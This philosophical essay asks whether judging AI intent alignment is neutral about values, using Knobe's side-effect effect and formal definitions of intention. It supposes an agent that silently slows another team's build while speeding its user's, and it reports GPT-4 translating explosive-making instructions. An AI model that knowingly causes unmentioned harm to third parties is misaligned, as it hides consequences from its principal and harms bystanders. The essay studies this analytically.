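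The definition is appealing because it separates getting a system to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what her employer wants. She may buy apples because she thinks he likes them, when he prefers oranges. She may also fail to foresee a side effect, or not realise that he would mind it. These mistakes make her a worse assistant without making her less aligned. So it seems that a developer could build an aligned system without settling what is good, and that people with very different values could agree on whether a system is aligned.

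This kind of neutrality applies only to the values of whoever judges whether the system is aligned, which shouldn't affect the judgment. The principal's values still matter a great deal, because the system is trying to do what the principal wants.

Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system, and he finds "what H wants" even more problematic. He also rejects treating whatever developers trained a system to do as its motive. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. So for now, someone has to judge what a system is trying to do, and the side-effect effect could influence that judgment.

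### The challenge

The argument against neutrality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a system is intent-aligned depends on what its principal intended and what the system intended.
2. People settle both questions by making ordinary judgments about intention.
3. These judgments depend partly on whether the person judging thinks the outcome is good or bad.
4. Therefore, a verdict on whether a system is intent-aligned depends partly on the judge's values.

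The conclusion is only about people's judgments of what a system is trying to do. A system might be trying to do what its principal wants even if people judge that it isn't. But developers have to rely on these judgments when they train and release systems. And if Knobe is right that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, even a more careful judge who used that concept would not reach a neutral answer.

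The argument applies separately to the principal's intentions and the system's. A developer that misjudges what principals intend may train a system to pursue the wrong thing. If it misjudges what the system intends, it may release a misaligned system or reject an aligned one.

### A faster build

Suppose Maya leads a team of programmers. Their build, the process that turns source code into a working program, takes 40 minutes, and she asks an AI agent to make it faster. The agent finds a setting on a server that her team shares with another team. Changing the setting will cut her team's build to 20 minutes. It will also change the other team's build time, which is now 30 minutes, to 40 minutes in the harm version and 20 in the help version. The agent tells Maya this. She says she doesn't care at all what happens to the other team's build and just wants hers to be faster, so the agent changes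 the setting.

If people judged Maya as they judge the chairman, most would say she slowed the other team down intentionally, but not that she sped it up intentionally. Someone might conclude that the slowdown was part of what she intended the agent to do.

That conclusion has strange consequences. Suppose the agent finds a different setting that gives Maya the same 20-minute build without affecting the other team. If she intended the slowdown, using this setting would give her less than she intended. And if the other team later sped its build up again, the agent would have a reason to slow it down a second time. Both ideas would baffle Maya, because she accepted the slowdown but didn't ask for it. People who say that she slowed the other team down intentionally presumably don't mean that the slowdown was part of her instructions.

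In this example, the judge's values also make little difference to whether the agent seems aligned, because in both versions the agent told Maya what would happen and then did what she asked.

The verdict is more likely to change if the agent foresees the effect on the other team but doesn't mention it. Suppose it changes the setting only because this is the easiest way to speed up Maya's build. In the harm version, a judge may say that the agent intentionally slowed the other team down, which Maya never asked for, and call it misaligned. In the help version, the same judge may say that the agent was only trying to speed up Maya's build, and call it aligned, even though its aim is the same in both versions. The challenge is therefore more serious for judgments about the system than for judgments about a principal who knows what will happen.

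The judge may still have a fair complaint in the harm version. Christiano thinks an aligned system would also try to find out what its principal wants, weighing how important a decision is against how annoying a question would be. An agent that doesn't mention the slowdown may be doing this badly, and a judge can criticise it for not asking without deciding that it meant to slow anyone down.

### Trying, wanting and intending

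One reply is that the asymmetry is much weaker for the words Christiano's definition uses. The definition concerns what a system is trying to do and what its principal wants, and doesn't contain "intentionally". Most people deny that the chairman had an intention to harm the environment, just as they deny that he had one to help it.

Developers who combine several raters' answers by majority vote exaggerate the asymmetry for "intentionally" but reduce it for "his intention". In Knobe's study, 29% of participants said that the harm was his intention. If each of five raters independently has a 29% chance of saying so, at least three of them will agree that it was only about 15% of the time.

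The reply weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. At the 42% that McCann found for "intended", a majority of five raters would still say yes about 35% of the time. The asymmetry also extends to what people say the chairman wanted. The story about David's coin can't show whether "trying" is less affected, because it contained no side effect. And a judge who has to decide whether a system has "intent alignment" may easily end up asking what it did intentionally.

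### A definition without good or bad

Another reply is to replace the ordinary concept of intention with a technical one. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from much the same idea as the test for graders, which is whether an agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on an earlier definition of intention and corrects a problem with it. Suppose an algorithm that recommends videos gets a reward whenever the user keeps watching. If the user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm gets its reward whatever it recommends. According to the paper, the earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, although it can't influence whether that happens. Under the corrected definition, an agent can only intend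 outcomes that it believes it can affect.

For a single choice with certain effects, the corrected definition comes down to this condition:

*u*(*a*) ≤ *u*(*a*′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under *a*)

Here *a* is what the agent did, *a*′ is something else it could have done, *Y* is a set of outcomes, and *u* is how much the agent values the overall result. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if guaranteeing them would have made *a*′ at least as good as *a*, and no smaller set would have been enough. The second condition excludes side effects that merely accompany the outcomes the agent cares about.

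Suppose Maya values each minute saved on her own build at 1 point, puts no value on the other team's time, and subtracts 1 point for the trouble of changing the setting. Changing the setting is then worth 20 − 1 = 19 points to her. The table shows what leaving the setting alone would be worth to her if different outcomes were guaranteed anyway.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of leaving the setting alone | At least 19? |
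|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The other team's build changes by ten minutes | 0 | No |
| Maya's build takes 20 minutes | 20 | Yes |
| Both | 20 | Yes, but a smaller set is enough |

Maya therefore intends to speed up her own build but not to affect the other team's. The numbers are the same whether that build gets slower or faster, so the definition gives the same answer for harm and help.

The answer changes if Maya is spiteful. Suppose slowing the other team down is worth 10 points to her, which makes changing the setting worth 29. Leaving the setting alone would be worth 20 if only her own faster build were guaranteed, 10 if only the slowdown were, and 30 if both were. She would leave it alone only if both were guaranteed, so she intends both. More generally, she intends the slowdown only if it is worth more to her than the 1 point of trouble. If it is worth less, a guaranteed faster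 build would be enough to make her leave the setting alone.

The answer therefore depends on Maya's values, not the judge's. *The Reasons that Agents Act* also proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The slowdown doesn't lead to anything the indifferent Maya values, so she can't intend it, however bad anyone else thinks it is.

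The badness of the slowdown still matters for blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow people to be blameworthy for outcomes they did not intend, but not praiseworthy for them. On their scale from 0 to 1, Maya's blameworthiness for the slowdown is 1, because it was certain to happen if she had the setting changed, would not have happened otherwise, and would have taken no effort to avoid. Her praiseworthiness for the speedup is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their "blameworthy" is close to what other people call "responsible". A judge using their approach can treat harm and help differently when she assigns responsibility, while giving the same answer about intention in both cases.

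### Which neutral definition?

Other technical definitions also treat harm and help alike but count both as intended. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability is above some threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim. Under this definition, someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers are certain to die if it explodes.

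Identifying these side effects does not require knowing what the agent values. Since Maya is certain of the effect on the other team, she obliquely intends it in both versions.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, also proposes a definition of direct intent, the kind that normally requires an aim. But an agent can meet this definition without wanting the result if it knew of an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this by pointing out that courts can't observe a person's aims directly. If someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, it is reasonable to conclude that he aimed to harm her. Read literally, however, the definition also implies that Maya directly intended the slowdown, because leaving the setting alone would have been less likely to cause it.

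A technical definition can thus remove the asymmetry, but someone still has to choose between definitions that give opposite answers. The narrow definition is better for telling a system what to do. An instruction to bring about everything the principal obliquely intends would include anything almost certain to follow, such as the server's extra electricity use. Ashton admits that on his own definition, a bomber who plants a bomb instead of going shopping obliquely intends not to go shopping.

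The broad definition is more useful for holding someone responsible. Ashton expects algorithms to do things that would be crimes if a person did them, more often as a side effect than as an aim. A definition that covered only aims would miss most of these cases.

Some researchers instead measure intention by degrees. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes an "intention quotient" to help determine responsibility when an autonomous system causes harm. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, score whole systems from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and average the scores.

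None of the five dimensions in Chiappetta and Mahari's test refers to whether an outcome is good or bad. But the test rates how much a system behaves like something with intentions, so it can't show whether Maya's agent intended the slowdown. Nobody has validated the test yet, and it may rely on human scorers. If they are more willing to say that a system foresaw a harm than a benefit, as people are with the chairman, a system could get a higher foresight score when the outcome is harmful.

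### How the judge's values can return

Even a neutral formula needs someone to describe the situation, and the description can change which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track that loops back to the main one, where hitting a man will stop it. If the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate outcomes, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it treats them as one outcome, she intends his death, because that outcome stops the trolley.

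The same problem arises if the server setting works by making the other team's jobs wait while Maya's run. If the model treats "Maya's jobs go first" and "the other team's build takes longer" as separate outcomes, she intends only the first. If it combines them into one outcome, "the other team waits", she intends that outcome, because guaranteeing it would give her a faster build. A judge who disapproves of the slowdown may find the combined description more natural. To keep disapproval from influencing the description, researchers could set the rules for describing outcomes before they know whether a side effect is good or bad.

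The judgment also depends on which alternatives are compared, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the judge include what society regards as the moral choice. Suppose Maya could have made her build just as fast without affecting the other team, but with 6 points of trouble instead of 1. If the judge includes this option, Maya also intends to save herself the extra trouble. That describes her motives fairly and makes her look worse. But she still doesn't intend the slowdown, because she doesn't value it. Moral norms can therefore reveal more of her reasons without attributing false ones to her.

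We also cannot directly observe what an AI system values, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* includes a behavioural version of the definition. This version tests whether the system changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed. GPT-4 told a user who seemed to be having a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get him to seek help.

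The test can also mislead. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4, or the mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

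Something similar could happen with Maya's agent. To find out whether it intended the slowdown, a researcher might tell it that the other team's build will get slower anyway. A model trained to avoid harm might then look for ways to protect the other team. A researcher who applied the test mechanically would see this change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that the agent had intended the slowdown. Telling the agent that the other team's build will get faster anyway would probably not change its behaviour. The test could therefore reproduce the side-effect effect even though the formula doesn't refer to good or bad. To avoid this, the researcher should change the situation without drawing the agent's attention to the harm, and check whether any change in its behaviour makes sense as a response to the outcome being guaranteed.

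### What Maya's choice reveals

Defenders of neutrality can also argue that people use the goodness or badness of an outcome only to work out what is in someone's mind. If so, a judge who knew exactly what Maya wanted would no longer need to rely on their own values.

The build example shows how much a judge could learn this way. Suppose Maya had said nothing about the other team. Let *w* be the value she puts on a minute of its time, where a minute of her own team's time is worth 1. In the harm version, changing the setting is worth 19 − 10*w* to her. Since she goes ahead, *w* can't be more than 1.9. In the help version, the change is worth 19 + 10*w* and she also goes ahead, so *w* can't be less than −1.9.

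The harm version therefore rules out that she cares much more about the other team's time than about her own. The help version rules out only extreme hostility toward the other team, which nobody would have expected. We can reasonably learn more about her attitude from the harm version, but neither version shows that she wants to slow the other team down. Under the narrow definition, she would intend the slowdown only if *w* were below −0.1, and she might go ahead even if she cared about the other team as much as her own.

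So this reply can justify thinking Maya is not especially considerate, but her choice alone doesn't justify saying she intended the harm. The reply also seems incomplete as an account of how people judge, because the asymmetry remained when the usual chairman and the happy one had matching desires. Two judges who disagree about what counts as harm could also draw different conclusions from the same transcript, so they would do better to ask what Maya herself regards as harm.

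### Do principals want a system to be neutral?

Perhaps neutrality is the wrong goal, because most people would want an assistant to be more careful about harm than about help. Suppose Maya's agent doesn't yet know her views and estimates a 30% chance that she would object to slowing the other team down and a 1% chance that she would object to speeding it up. It should probably ask her in the harm version and go ahead in the help version. This asymmetry fits Christiano's definition, because it comes from the agent's best guess about what Maya wants.

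But once Maya has said she doesn't care, her wishes no longer give the agent a reason to be careful. If it should still protect the other team, the reason must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the company that employs both teams. If the company is the principal, the agent has to consider everyone's time. Suppose Maya's team runs its build once a day and the other team runs its build three times. In the harm version, the change saves Maya's team 20 minutes a day but takes 30 from the other team, so the company presumably wouldn't want it. Choosing whose wishes count can therefore settle a moral question before anyone judges an intention.

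The law offers a precedent for a concept of intent that isn't neutral about values. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent is "a normative tool" that the law uses to assign blame and manage risk, among other things, and has never simply been a report on what is in someone's mind. A developer could likewise define intent to suit its own purposes, but it would then have to defend those purposes and could no longer claim that intent alignment leaves questions of value open.

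### Would people accept the verdicts?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* claims to capture the common-sense notion of intent. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By the paper's definition, Bob did not intend to destroy the car, and most people would probably agree.

However, the paper also describes destroying the car as "unintentional". People would probably disagree, because Bob, like the chairman, knowingly causes a bad side effect in pursuit of money. The paper notes that philosophers distinguish the intention with which someone acts from intentional action, but its formal definition states when an agent "intentionally causes" an outcome. The narrow definition matches how people use "intend" reasonably well, but not how they use "intentionally".

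People would probably judge Maya the same way. They might accept that she wasn't trying to slow the other team down but reject the claim that she didn't do it intentionally. In one of Sytsma and colleagues' studies, nobody agreed that the chairman acted "knowingly" while denying that he acted "intentionally". A direct test would give people the build example and ask them to rate both claims about Maya.

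This matters for specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Suppose a specification tells a model to do what the user intends and never to harm anyone intentionally. If the developer means "intentionally" in the narrow sense, the model is allowed to slow the other team down, because neither it nor Maya aims to do so. But the other team would probably read the same sentence as a promise that the model won't knowingly slow them down. They would feel misled, and a formula showing that the slowdown was unintended would hardly reassure them.

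The developer could adopt the broad definition, but then the rule would forbid almost every decision that leaves someone slightly worse off. If the developer left "intentionally" undefined, raters checking whether the model follows the specification would fall back on the ordinary meaning. The model might do the same, since some language models also show the side-effect effect. The developer would then not know which rule it was enforcing.

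A better specification would leave the word out and state separate rules. It could tell the model to pursue what the principal is trying to achieve, report any significant side effects it expects, and avoid causing serious harm to other people, whether or not anyone is aiming at that harm. Maya's agent would then work towards a faster build, tell her about the effect on the other team, and check whether a ten-minute delay is serious enough to rule out the change.

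Under these rules, people could judge what Maya and her agent are aiming at without first agreeing on what is good. The rule about serious harm requires the developer to take a position on values, but users and other affected people can read the rule and object.
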